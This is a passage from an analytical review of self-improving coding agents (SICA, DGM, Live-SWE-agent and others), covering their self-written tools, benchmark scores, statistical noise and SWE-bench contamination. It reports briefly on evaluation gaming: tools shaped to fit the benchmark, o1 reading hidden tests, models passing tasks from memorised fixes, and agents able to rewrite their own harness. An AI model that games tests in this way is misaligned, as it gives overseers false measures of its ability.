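A later change made `insert` put new text after the given line instead of before it. The description still gave only "line number where to insert text", so the model had to guess whether the text would go before or after that line. The new version also rejects line 0, which makes it impossible to insert anything above the first line of a file. The command works in most cases, so a benchmark score would hardly reveal the fault.

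### SICA's editors and search tools

Robeyns and colleagues list 14 updates to SICA from their main run. Ten concern file editing and four concern finding code. The first update was a "smart editor" that chooses an editing method to suit the change. Later updates added a faster way to overwrite files and let the agent edit by line range or diff. A diff lists the lines to remove and add, with a few unchanged lines around them to mark the place. Other updates cleaned up the inputs to the smart editor, checked the state of files after an edit, treated files over 100 KB differently and shortened the diffs that the editor returns to the model.

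One of the search tools uses ripgrep, a fast text-search program, to extract and summarise relevant code. The most important search tool is the symbol locator, which SICA added in its ninth update to find where the code defines a given function or class. A text search for `page_count` in `pager.py` and the files around it would return every call to the function and every comment that mentions it. The symbol locator can go straight to the definition because it parses the code into a syntax tree, which represents definitions and calls as different kinds of element.

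SICA later combined the two methods, using a text search to find files that might contain the definition and then the syntax tree to confirm which one does. The final update saved more time by parsing only the relevant parts of a file.

The symbol locator improved results on several sets of tasks, but Robeyns and colleagues remark that it was perhaps exploiting the fact that most of their benchmark tasks were in Python. A locator built on Python syntax trees can't read Java or Rust. One of their four benchmarks consists entirely of finding symbol definitions, so SICA had a direct incentive to build this tool. The choice of benchmark therefore shaped the tool, but this is milder than gaming the evaluation, because finding definitions is useful in any Python project, including SICA's own code.

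Robeyns and colleagues also did a second run on two sets of difficult questions. AIME is a mathematics competition for secondary school students, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. This time SICA wrote helpers for reasoning, including:

- a geometry specialist
- a calculator for symbolic algebra, built on SymPy
- an independent checker for mathematical answers
- a component that guides the model through systematic mathematical reasoning

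SICA's reasoning aids helped very little. Its reasoning agent runs on o3-mini, which alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond, while the whole system averaged 76% across the two. In the run records, the main agent often just passed the question to the reasoning agent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the crude reasoning aids interrupted a model that had already learned in training how to reason at length. Editing tools let the model act on files, which it otherwise couldn't do, whereas instructions on how to think may interfere with what it already does well.

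### How new were these tools?

Human developers had already built close equivalents of most of the tools DGM wrote for itself. This is hard to reconcile with Sakana AI's claim that DGM's open-ended search helps it find "truly novel solutions".

String replacement is the clearest case. Anthropic described its own SWE-bench agent in a post written before any system had passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified. The agent ran on the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that DGM used and had two tools, bash and an editor. Anthropic's developers tried several ways of editing files and found string replacement the most reliable. Their editor takes inputs called `old_str` and `new_str` and makes the change only if `old_str` matches exactly one place in the file. Node 24's editor uses the same input names and the same rule.

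Anthropic's agent scored 49% on the full benchmark, and DGM's best agent scored 50% on 200 of the tasks. The task sets differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but DGM's best agent seems to have done about as well as a simple human-built agent that already existed.

DGM's base agent looks like a stripped-down version of Anthropic's. Anthropic says its bash tool's description covers escaping inputs, the lack of internet access and running commands in the background, and the bash tool in DGM's base agent has instructions on all three. If Zhang and colleagues did start from Anthropic's design and remove the precise editing, the search partly restored what they had taken out. o1, which proposed each change, could see the agent's code, including the editor's description, which listed the missing features: "No partial/line-range edits or partial viewing are supported."

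The Polyglot editor also resembles an existing tool. In March 2025, two months before the DGM paper appeared, Anthropic released an editing tool for developers. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic API*, lists its commands as `view` (with an optional range), `str_replace`, `create`, `insert` and `undo_edit`. DGM's Polyglot agent has all five, under the same names, plus the old `edit`. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* specifies that `insert` adds text after the given line, and that line 0 means the beginning of the file. DGM's correction to its own `insert` brought it closer to this rule but did not include the line 0 case.

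This similarity doesn't prove that the agents copied anything, and they had no internet access through their bash tool. But a later edition of Anthropic's *Text editor tool* shows that Anthropic had an earlier version of the tool for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data for either that model or o1 could have included these commands. The published experiments can't show whether the agents remembered a design or worked it out again.

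The workflow changes had precedents as well. Robeyns and colleagues cite best-of-N sampling (generating several answers and choosing one) as an early technique for getting more out of language models. Zhang and colleagues list self-reflection and memory among the common parts of hand-built agents. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes a human-built agent from about the same period, in which Claude does the work and o1 serves as an "ensembler" for its attempts.

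DGM's base agent already contained parts of this workflow. Its code had a routine for running regression tests, and it imported functions for scoring a test report and breaking ties between candidates. The agent's main routine didn't use them until DGM connected them. That took a sensible decision and some working code, but it is a smaller achievement than inventing candidate selection from nothing.

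Human developers borrow heavily too, so novelty is a demanding standard. Engine Labs, another company that builds coding agents, noticed that two new high-scoring entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard seemed to use editing tools based on Anthropic's published code. Augment Code openly started from Anthropic's design. DGM automates this work, so no person had to write the editor or decide which version to keep, and the search could replace an awkward implementation like node 6's with a better one.

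SICA's tools also follow established practice. Code editors have had a "go to definition" command for decades, and diffs are even older. The researchers complained that SICA's early ideas strongly influenced its later ones, and the list of updates is consistent with that. The smart editor came first, and several later updates extend or repair it. The symbol locator came ninth, and two of the remaining five updates refine it.

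Path dependence may be only part of the explanation. One of SICA's four benchmarks tests file editing and another tests finding symbols, and its utility formula rewards speed and low cost. Even an agent uninfluenced by its earlier choices might have returned to faster editing, because the scoring rewarded it.

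## Can an agent build its tools in the middle of a task?

SICA and DGM write their tools in advance and use the same set for every later task. Live-SWE-agent, which appeared in November 2025, writes tools while it is fixing a bug and starts the next bug without them. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that no fixed set suits every task, and that tools evolved on one benchmark with one model may not work as well elsewhere. Their method adds some text to an existing agent's prompts and needs no search beforehand.

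### A prompt and a reminder

That agent is mini-SWE-agent, the harness of about 100 lines whose only tool is bash. In each reply, the model explains its reasoning and gives exactly one shell command. The harness runs the command and returns the exit code and output. This repeats until the model issues a fixed submission command or the run reaches 250 steps or $3. Each command runs in a new subshell, so directory changes don't carry over, but saved files do. A script the model writes in one step is therefore available in all later steps.

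Xia and colleagues first added instructions to the opening prompt. They told the model that it could write its own tools in Python, gave an example of saving and running one, and asked for informative output and error messages. The tools didn't have to be general, as long as they helped with the current task. They also told the model to write at least a simple editing tool, so it only had to design the editor, not come up with the idea.

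They also added a reminder that the harness attaches to the output of each command. It prompts the model to review its steps, decide whether a new tool would help, and not rule one out just because it has bash. If the output runs to 10,000 characters or more, the harness shows only the first and last 5,000 and replaces the reminder with a warning that suggests a narrower command or a tool for viewing fewer lines.

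The loop does not change. Unlike a DGM tool, a Live-SWE-agent tool has no separate description for the harness to pass on. It is just a script on disk, and the model can call it because the script's text is still in the conversation. Two of the scripts that Xia and colleagues show are in `/tmp`, outside the project, which is sensible because the submission command adds every new file in the repository to the patch.

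Xia and colleagues describe this as an agent that evolves its own scaffold "on the fly". That description is loose, since the harness code is the same before and after a task. They present tool creation as a first step, and suggest that future agents could also change their prompts and workflows during a task.

Xia and colleagues argue against writing all the tools at the start because the agent often learns what it needs only after looking at the problem, and it revises its tools as it goes. They add that a large set of tools can confuse the model. However, they did not test the obvious alternative of giving mini-SWE-agent a good editor and a good search tool from the first step.

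### Four of the tools

The editor solves a problem with `sed`, the standard Unix command for changing text in a file. Suppose that the model wants to fix `page_count` in the `pager.py` example and types one slash where the file has two. The commands below are invented, but the two responses match the behaviour that Xia and colleagues describe:

```
sed -i 's|len(items) / size|(len(items) + size - 1) // size|' pager.py
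    → exit code 0, no output

python /tmp/edit.py pager.py 412 "len(items) / size" "(len(items) + size - 1) // size"
    → Warning: 'len(items) / size' not found in line 412
```

`sed` found nothing to replace and left the file unchanged, but the model gets the same response as after a successful edit, so it may spend several steps looking for the reason the bug is still there. The self-written editor makes the failure visible. It also changes only the lines that the model specifies. Even with the right number of slashes, `sed` would have changed `full_pages` as well.

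The search tool finds a piece of text in a chosen folder and shows the code around each match. It skips folders that rarely matter, such as `.git` and `node_modules`, and stops after 20 matches so that a common word doesn't fill the context window. This limit means it may miss an important match. The shell can do the same search with a long command, but the model would have to get every option right each time, and some older versions of `grep` lack the option for skipping folders.

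A third tool prints, in readable form, the language-related fields of MARC files, which store library records. The model wrote it for a task that used such files as test cases. The task came from Open Library, a project that catalogues books. The tool reads binary records with Open Library's own reader, so it shows how the project's code interprets them. This helps in debugging that code, but a fault in the reader would also distort the printout.

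The fourth tool analyses files in the Go programming language. It finds the definitions of functions and structs (Go's record types), the places that mention a given name, and the file's imports. It searches with text patterns based on Go's syntax, a cruder method than the syntax tree that SICA's symbol locator uses. With this tool, the agent solved an issue in the music server Navidrome that the best earlier agent had not. One solved task is weak evidence that the tool was the reason, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

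Xia and colleagues also looked at how much the tools vary. They used a text-embedding model to turn each script into a list of numbers, then plotted the scripts so that similar ones lie close together. Editors, viewers and search tools form separate clusters, and scripts for Open Library form their own. The editors are widely spread, which Xia and colleagues take as a sign that the agent adapts them to the problem. But the plot only shows differences in the scripts' text, so the spread may also come from the model repeatedly writing much the same editor with different code.

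### Results on complete benchmarks

Mini-SWE-agent is a natural baseline, since it is Live-SWE-agent without the added text. The SWE-bench website also uses it to compare models in its default view of SWE-bench Verified. Xia and colleagues report these results for all 500 tasks:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Extra tasks solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 16 | $0.04 → $0.05 |
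| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 17 | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | 24 | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 16 | $0.46 → $0.48 |

Each agent attempted each task only once, and a three-point gap is small enough for luck to matter. If the two agents' scores were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The true probability is lower because both agents face the same tasks, many of which both will always solve or both will always fail. There was also a gain in all four comparisons, which is hard to attribute to luck. However, Xia and colleagues reused published baseline results where they could, so small differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

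SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benchmark, with 731 public tasks from 11 repositories in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Xia and colleagues compared their agent, Live-SWE-agent, with SWE-agent, a harness of nearly 7,000 lines with hand-written tools for viewing and editing files. Both ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of the tasks and SWE-agent 43.6%, a difference of 16 tasks. This comparison comes closest to testing self-written tools against good ready-made ones, but the two harnesses differ in much more than their tools.

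Another group, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), reported less favourable results in *AgentSPEX* after running both agents on SWE-bench Verified with two later Anthropic models. With Claude Opus 4.5, Live-SWE-agent scored 78.0% and mini-SWE-agent 76.8%. With Claude Opus 4.6, Live-SWE-agent fell to 71.2% while mini-SWE-agent scored 75.6%, a difference of 22 tasks.

Wang, Huang and colleagues were promoting a harness of their own, which scored about 77% with both models. They suggest that agents mixing prompts and control logic in Python code are sensitive to a change of model. But these two agents share the same loop, so that can't explain the gap between them. The main difference is the text about tools, so a prompt that helped several models in 2025 seems to have hurt a newer one. Perhaps Opus 4.6 already edited files well through the shell and the constant reminders made it do worse, but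 the published scores can't confirm this.

The Live-SWE-agent website ranks models by their scores in this harness, and Xia and colleagues present the ranking as a fairer test than comparing models inside different proprietary harnesses. But if the harness can lower a model's score, the ranking mixes the ability to fix bugs with the ability to benefit from making tools. Xia and colleagues consider measuring both an advantage.

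### The experiments on 50 tasks

To find out which addition mattered, Xia and colleagues ran three versions of the agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| Version | Solved | Tools written per task |
|---|---|---|
| No tool creation (mini-SWE-agent) | 31 of 50 (62%) | 0 |
| Prompt only | 32 of 50 (64%) | 2.92 |
| Prompt and reminder | 38 of 50 (76%) | 3.28 |

The gain here is 14 points, but the same model gained only 4.8 points on all 500 tasks. The difference comes almost entirely from the baseline. Mini-SWE-agent solves 70.6% of the full benchmark, or about 35 tasks in a typical set of 50, but it solved only 31 here. Live-SWE-agent scored 76%, close to its 75.4% on the full benchmark. The random sample happened to include more tasks than usual that mini-SWE-agent fails, which is unsurprising with only 50 tasks.

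The results for GPT-5 follow the same pattern. Mini-SWE-agent scored 60% on the 50 tasks and 65.0% on the full set, while Live-SWE-agent scored about 68% on both. Xia and colleagues also report these gains as relative changes, so the 14-point gain for Claude 4.5 Sonnet appears as 22.6%.

The reminder's effect is just as uncertain. It seems to add 12 points, more than double the gain from both additions on the full benchmark, yet the agent wrote only about one more tool for every three tasks. Xia and colleagues explain that the reminder leads to tools that fit the issue better. It might also help simply because it makes the model stop and review its progress after each step. Testing a reminder that didn't mention tools would have separated the two explanations.

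The only large effect in these experiments was a drop for GPT-5-Nano, the smallest model that Xia and colleagues tried. It solved 22 of the 50 tasks with mini-SWE-agent but only 7 with Live-SWE-agent. Its run records show that it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5-mini solved one fewer task with Live-SWE-agent on this sample, but 16 more on the full benchmark.

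Xia and colleagues conclude that the method works better with stronger models. GPT-5-Nano's collapse does suggest that a model needs some minimum ability, but above that minimum, the gains on the full benchmark don't rise steadily with model strength. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest baseline in the table above but gained no more than GPT-5-mini.

In another test on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 23 and mini-SWE-agent solved 20. A difference of three tasks is too small to show much.

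### The comparison with evolved agents

Xia and colleagues also compare their agent with three systems that evolve offline. They report that Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0% of a set of 60 tasks, against 50.0% for SICA, 53.3% for DGM and 56.7% for HGM, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants score. The three lower figures come from an experiment in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-5 wrote the self-modifications and GPT-5-mini solved the tasks. All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the tasks.

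Live-SWE-agent probably ran on GPT-5-mini as well, because its 65.0% is close to the 63.0% it scored on the full benchmark with that model and well below the 75.4% it scored with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Xia and colleagues use Claude unless they state otherwise, and using it here would have made the comparison badly unfair.

Even with the same model, the agents have different starting points. With GPT-5-mini and no tool creation, mini-SWE-agent solves 59.8% of the full benchmark. If it does about as well on these 60 tasks, this unmodified 100-line harness beats all three evolved agents, and most of Live-SWE-agent's lead comes from its better base agent. In that case, the comparison gives little evidence on whether it is better to write tools in advance or during the task.

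The evolved agents had an advantage because they developed on the same 60 tasks that provided their final scores, while Live-SWE-agent had no practice on them. But SICA could make no further changes after 360 of its 800 planned task evaluations, because its requests repeatedly grew too long for the model's context window.

A larger HGM run allows a fairer comparison. Its starting agent solved 53.2% of all 500 tasks with GPT-5-mini, and after 8,000 evaluations its best agent solved 61.4%. Live-SWE-agent solved 63.0%, only eight more tasks, although HGM had the advantage of searching on the same benchmark used to score it.

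The ranking is also out of date. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites an offline system by Liu and colleagues that solved 78.3% of the same 60 tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model is different, so this doesn't settle which approach is better, but it shows that offline evolution can exceed its 2025 scores.

The strongest argument for Live-SWE-agent is cost. On the 60 tasks, DGM's search took 1,231 hours of allocated processor time and HGM's took 517. Xia and colleagues cite a cost of about $22,000 for one DGM run in its original set-up. Live-SWE-agent avoids that cost and adds 12 cents per task with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. At that rate, the extra spending would match one DGM run only after more than 180,000 tasks.

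### What happens to the tools afterwards

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools at the end of each task, so a tool has to be worth its cost within that task. Zhou and colleagues express the cost of each use as

cost per use = (cost of building the tool) / N + (cost of running it once)

where N is the number of uses. Suppose that writing an editor costs two cents and each use saves half a cent compared with plain shell commands. The agent has to use the editor four times to break even, which is plausible for an editor and unlikely for a script that reads one unusual file. Xia and colleagues count the tools that the agent writes but not how often it uses each one. The averages suggest that the tools paid for themselves with GPT-5, whose cost per task fell by a cent, and did not with the other three models.

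Starting from scratch on each task is also wasteful. At 3.28 tools per task, one run through SWE-bench Verified would produce about 1,600 scripts, probably including hundreds of editors, whereas DGM had to write its editor only once. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools as skills, which are stored procedures that an agent can load when a later task needs them. A skill may include a script and instructions on when and how to use it.

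Saving everything creates new problems, though. Zhou and colleagues describe *Library Drift*, a study in which letting skills accumulate without limit made it harder for the agent to retrieve the right one and gave it irrelevant guidance. To address this, the study recorded how much each skill contributed, retired those that didn't help and capped the size of the collection. In another study that they review, agents built new skills from faulty ones, so deleting the original faulty skill didn't remove the ones derived from it. In a third study, agents in 15 of 60 runs wrote lasting rules to prevent failures that had never happened.

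Live-SWE-agent avoids all of this by forgetting. A bad tool can spoil one task, but it can't affect the next.

### Coding agents in everyday use

As of September 2026, Zhou and colleagues list 14 commercial and open-source coding agents with a documented way of carrying their own updates into later work. Most keep project notes or written procedures, and few change the harness itself. None trains its model on the user's repository.

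Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, creates skills from experience and updates them. Replit Agent can save a procedure it has learned as a skill for the project, and Letta Code keeps successive versions of its skills. Google's Gemini CLI drafts skills and memory changes, but adopts them only after the user approves. These skills are more like written instructions than like DGM's rebuilt editor, although they can contain scripts.

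DeepSeek Harness could let an agent change the loop that runs it, which Live-SWE-agent can't do. According to Zhou and colleagues, its models, tools, storage and even its execution loop are plugins, which the system can replace while running. In "creator mode", a developer or an agent can inspect the running system, test a temporary plugin in memory, and save a combination of plugins for later sessions. Such deep changes are also riskier, because a bad rule about when to stop can affect every task, while a misleading note affects only the tasks that retrieve it.

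A more basic problem with changing tools during a task is that the model may call a tool that no longer works as its description says. *From Prompt to Harness* (Li, 2026) builds a small teaching harness, Coderlet, from scratch. Coderlet avoids this problem by fixing its tool list before the first call to the model, so any change waits until a later request. Between runs, the agent can use its ordinary editing and command tools on Coderlet's own code, while a person directs the work and reviews each change. Live-SWE-agent can add tools in the middle of a task because its official tool list always contains only bash.

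There is much less evidence on whether any of this makes the products better. Zhou and colleagues included a product if its documentation described a way of keeping updates, without requiring proof that the updates helped. Li presents richer context and better tools as possible benefits of Coderlet's self-editing, but reports no measured gains.

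## How large are the benchmark gains, and how far can they be trusted?

In their main experiments, SICA's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% and DGM's from 20% to 50%. These gains are too large to be luck. But both systems started far below what the same language model could already score in a human-built harness, and the final scores are each the highest of many noisy ones. The benchmark has also lost much of its credibility since 2025.

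### SICA's run

Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA for 15 iterations at a cost of about $7,000. A typical round of self-editing cost about $6, so nearly all of the money went to testing. The table shows version 0 (the base agent), version 4 (which brought the first big jump on SWE-bench), and the last seven versions. Cost and time are averages per problem across all four benchmarks.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | File editing | Symbol location | LiveCodeBench | Cost | Time |
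|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 82% | 35% | 65% | $1.91 | 130 s |
| 4 | 38% | 88% | 31% | 54% | $2.70 | 148 s |
| 9 | 47% | 88% | 40% | 61% | $2.03 | 126 s |
| 10 | 46% | 87% | 41% | 66% | $1.77 | 107 s |
| 11 | 44% | 89% | 43% | 70% | $2.25 | 130 s |
| 12 | 44% | 91% | 38% | 64% | $1.58 | 104 s |
| 13 | 27% | 86% | 40% | 61% | $1.66 | 113 s |
| 14 | 53% | 94% | 34% | 67% | $2.20 | 117 s |
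| 15 | 51% | 91% | 40% | 71% | $1.70 | 115 s |

SICA's headline SWE-bench score of 53% came from version 14, and the final version scored 51%. Just before the peak, the score fell from 44% to 27%. Version 14 was probably not a repair of version 13, because SICA uses the version with the best utility so far to make the next edit.

The other scores moved much less. The LiveCodeBench score dropped to 54% at version 4 but finished six points above the start, a gain of three questions out of 50. Robeyns and colleagues blame the low symbol-location scores on poor data, since some tasks involve finding symbols in libraries that weren't installed.

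The SWE-bench scores include 17%, 27% and 53%, but a count of solved tasks out of 50 always gives an even percentage. The scores must come from some other kind of average, perhaps one that leaves out crashed runs.

Part of SICA's gain on SWE-bench is a gain in speed, because each task had a five-minute limit. With an hour per task, the base agent would probably have solved more than 17%.

### DGM's run and the human-built agents

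One DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of testing one agent on 60 tasks at $350. At that rate, testing the 41 or so working agents on all 500 tasks would have cost about $120,000, which explains why DGM relies on small samples. Testing on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs about $5.

On the 50 Polyglot exercises that guided the search, DGM's score rose from 14% to 38%. When Zhang and colleagues then tested the agents on the full benchmark, the base agent scored 14.2% and the best agent scored 30.7%.

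Zhang and colleagues also compared DGM with human-built agents. For SWE-bench they chose OpenHands, which in April 2025 had the highest score of any open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. Running on the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as DGM, OpenHands solved 102 of the same 200 tasks (51.0%), and DGM solved 100. OpenHands scored 53.0% on the full benchmark, so the 200 tasks seem to be slightly harder than average. They acknowledge that the best closed-source agents were still ahead.

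Zhang and colleagues compared DGM on Polyglot with Aider, which its developers had been testing on this benchmark for over a year. In their chart, the base agent scores below Aider and the best agent scores far above it. The conditions probably favoured DGM, because the comparison left out the second attempt that Aider gets on the leaderboard, while DGM's agent could still retry on its own before submitting.

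### How much of a score is luck

If an agent solves a share *p* of tasks in the long run, the standard error of its score on *n* tasks is

standard error = √( p · (1 − p) / n )

For a score of 50%, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points on 50 tasks and 3.5 points on 200. The long-run score usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so a measured 50% suggests a long-run score between 36% and 64% on 50 tasks, or between 43% and 57% on 200. Even so, SICA's gain is about four times the standard error of the difference between its two scores, and DGM's is more than six times.

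Part of this error comes from the sample of tasks, which may happen to be easy or hard. That part largely cancels out when two versions face the same tasks, which leaves the random variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by running 12 combinations of model, settings and harness ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points, which corresponds to about 4.7 points on 50 tasks and 2.4 on 200. The experiments didn't include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these figures are only a rough guide to SICA and DGM.

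Small differences early in a run can decide the result. Bjarnason and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to add a method to Django's class for splitting lists into pages. They set the model to always pick the most likely token, which in theory makes its output repeatable. Two runs still diverged after 93 identical tokens, when one wrote "Let me search" and the other wrote "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the task.

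Leaving out version 13, SICA's SWE-bench scores from version 9 onwards average 47.5% with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. That is no more variation than luck alone would produce, so there is no clear sign that SICA improved on the benchmark after version 9. Version 13 scored about 20 points below the others, too much to be luck, so either its edit made the agent worse or something went wrong during testing.

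The earlier rise, from an average of 17.5% for versions 0 to 3 to 33% for versions 4 to 8, is much more reliable because each average covers several versions.

### Why the best version looks better than it is

A system that tests many versions and reports the highest score tends to report a lucky one. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If several versions have the same long-run score *p*, and luck gives each measured score a standard deviation of σ, the highest measured score will on average be

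expected best score = p + κ · σ

where κ depends on the number of versions. It is 1.03 for four versions, 1.27 for six and 1.77 for sixteen. For SICA's six good versions, with *p* at 47.5% and σ at 4.7 points, the expected best score is about 53.5%. SICA's reported best is 53%, so those six versions may well have been equally good, and about 47% is a fairer estimate of what any of them would score if tested again.

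Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, observed the effect directly. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school math problems. The program kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of items. Hu and Tang also scored the rewrites on 600 separate items that were not used in that decision. When the fixed set had 16 items, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than the score on the separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements, so the program had many chances to keep a change that scored better by luck.

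DGM's Polyglot scores fit this pattern. The base agent, which was not selected for its score, solved 14.0% of the 50 search exercises and 14.2% of the full benchmark. The best agent solved 38% of the search exercises but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. Even 30.7% is slightly inflated, because the full benchmark includes the search exercises. If the best agent again solved 19 of those 50, it solved 50 of the other 175 (28.6%), compared with about 14.3% for the base agent. That is still twice the base agent's rate on exercises that had little or no part in the search, but the gain shrank from 24 points to about 14.

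Apart from luck, the drop may have occurred because the changes suit the failed search exercises better than others. o1 proposed each change after reading the hidden tests of one of those exercises.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the search on Polyglot to check its stability. Three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This is consistent with final scores of 38%, 42% and 42%, which would make the headline run the weakest of the three. DGM therefore seems quite reliable at finding an agent that scores about 40% on these 50 exercises. The repeats don't remove the winner's curse, though, because each run chose its winner by scores on the same 50 exercises. A repeat on SWE-bench would have cost another $22,000.

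The 50% score on SWE-bench is probably less affected by this bias. Hu and Tang list DGM's staged testing among the existing safeguards against noise, and the extra 140 tasks make it less likely that a version keeps a lucky score. But DGM still reports the best of the versions that reached the 200-task stage. If ten equally good versions had reached it, the highest score would overstate their ability by about four points.

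### Where the gains came from

Much of both gains came from fixing weak starting harnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 49% on the full benchmark in Anthropic's simple harness, so the 17% and 20% that SICA and DGM started from are poor measures of the model's ability. DGM's base harness limited performance so much that the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better in it, scoring 19.0%.

Later systems started with better harnesses and models, and they gained less. Wang, Piękos and colleagues ran SICA, DGM and their own HGM from the same starting agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares the newer system in its title with HGM.

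| System | Model solving the tasks | Tasks | Start | Best | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, original run | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 17% | 53% | 36 points |
| DGM, original run | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| SICA, re-run | GPT-5-mini | 60 | 40% | 50.0% | 10 points |
| DGM, re-run | GPT-5-mini | 60 | 40% | 53.3% | 13 points |
| HGM | GPT-5-mini | 60 | 40% | 56.7% | 17 points |
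| HGM, later run | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 | 68.3% | 73.3% | 5 points |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 | 68.3% | 78.3% | 10 points |

The last two gains are only three and six extra tasks out of 60, which is close to what luck can produce. The comparison is uneven because those two searches were limited to 200 task evaluations, a quarter of the 800 planned for the re-runs. A longer search might have gained more. It is also harder to add 30 points when the agent already solves two tasks in three.

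Better tools account for most of DGM's 30-point gain. Node 24, the version with the string-replacement editor, scored 40.5%, about 20 points above the starting agent. Some of those points may come from another change, the retry after an empty patch, which comes first in Zhang and colleagues' list of changes. The other 10 points came later, as DGM added summaries for long conversations and a routine that drafts three patches and picks one.

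Drafting several patches can raise a score without making any single attempt better. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, the model solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% in at least one of five attempts. The second figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the agent always recognises the correct patch, which DGM's agent often can't do with the project's existing tests. DGM's agent also costs more to run than an agent that makes one attempt, so comparing their scores doesn't show the gain at equal cost.

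Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made the comparison with a different system and gave each method the same limit of five rounds. They tested three models from Anthropic and OpenAI on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. One method used the rounds to rewrite the harness. Another kept the original harness, attempted each task five times and had the model pick the best attempt. The average score was 68.2% for the original harness with one attempt, 67.4% for the rewritten harness and 72.3% for the model's pick from five attempts.

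Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared harness evolution with repeated attempts, letting both methods use the task's real tests. Repeated attempts solved 82.0% of tasks. The rewritten harness solved 69.7% on a single attempt and 79.0% if any of five attempts counted. They conclude that the gains from harness evolution come largely from making many attempts.

This conclusion doesn't fully apply to DGM or SICA. The search ran for only five rounds, compared with DGM's 80, and it started from a harness that already worked well, so there was no clumsy editing tool to replace. Rewriting the harness for each task also beat repeated attempts by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. But the result suggests that once a harness has decent tools, spending the same money on extra attempts may work at least as well as rewriting the harness for ordinary programming tasks.

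### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

In April 2025, the best score that the SWE-bench team had confirmed for an open-source agent was in the low fifties. According to OpenAI, the leading score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. Strong models now solve about three-quarters of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent's 100-line harness. Polyglot scores have risen even more. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* cites a 2026 system that scored 93.3%, compared with 38% for DGM's best agent.

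Scores on SWE-bench Verified have little room left to rise. OpenAI's reviewers found faults in tasks that make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved everything else would score about 84%. The most common fault was a test that rejects correct solutions. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that names the function anything else fails. Other tests check for more than the task describes, as in a SymPy task that describes one bug but has tests covering three.

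A model can pass tests like these if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django added it around version 4.1. OpenAI also prompted several models to recall tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment from an Astropy fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a Django task and its fix from the task's identifier alone.

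The `edit_only` task and both of the recalled tasks are among the 200 that DGM used. It is unclear whether DGM's agent had memorised them, because it ran on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI didn't test. The base agent and its descendants shared any memorised answers, but the effect may not cancel out completely when their scores are compared. A better editor could help the agent get a remembered fix into the file, and the extra solved task would count as part of the harness's gain.

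Researchers disagree about how much memorisation raises scores. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that 32.67% of successful patches were for tasks whose issue text or comments already contained the solution. To find memorised fixes, *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) counted a task as contaminated if the model could complete distinctive code from the project, a sign that it had trained on that project, and the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff.

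Without the contaminated tasks, the ten best entries on the leaderboard lost more than 20% of their original score on tasks that take a developer one to four hours. SWE-bench Verified has at most 45 such tasks, so this loss affects only a small part of the benchmark. Wu and colleagues also found that the loss shrank from 40% for 2023 systems to 5% for 2025 systems, which they attribute to newer models being better at solving problems they haven't seen. The remaining tasks may also be harder for reasons other than contamination, since they are the tasks whose fixes developers later removed or rewrote.

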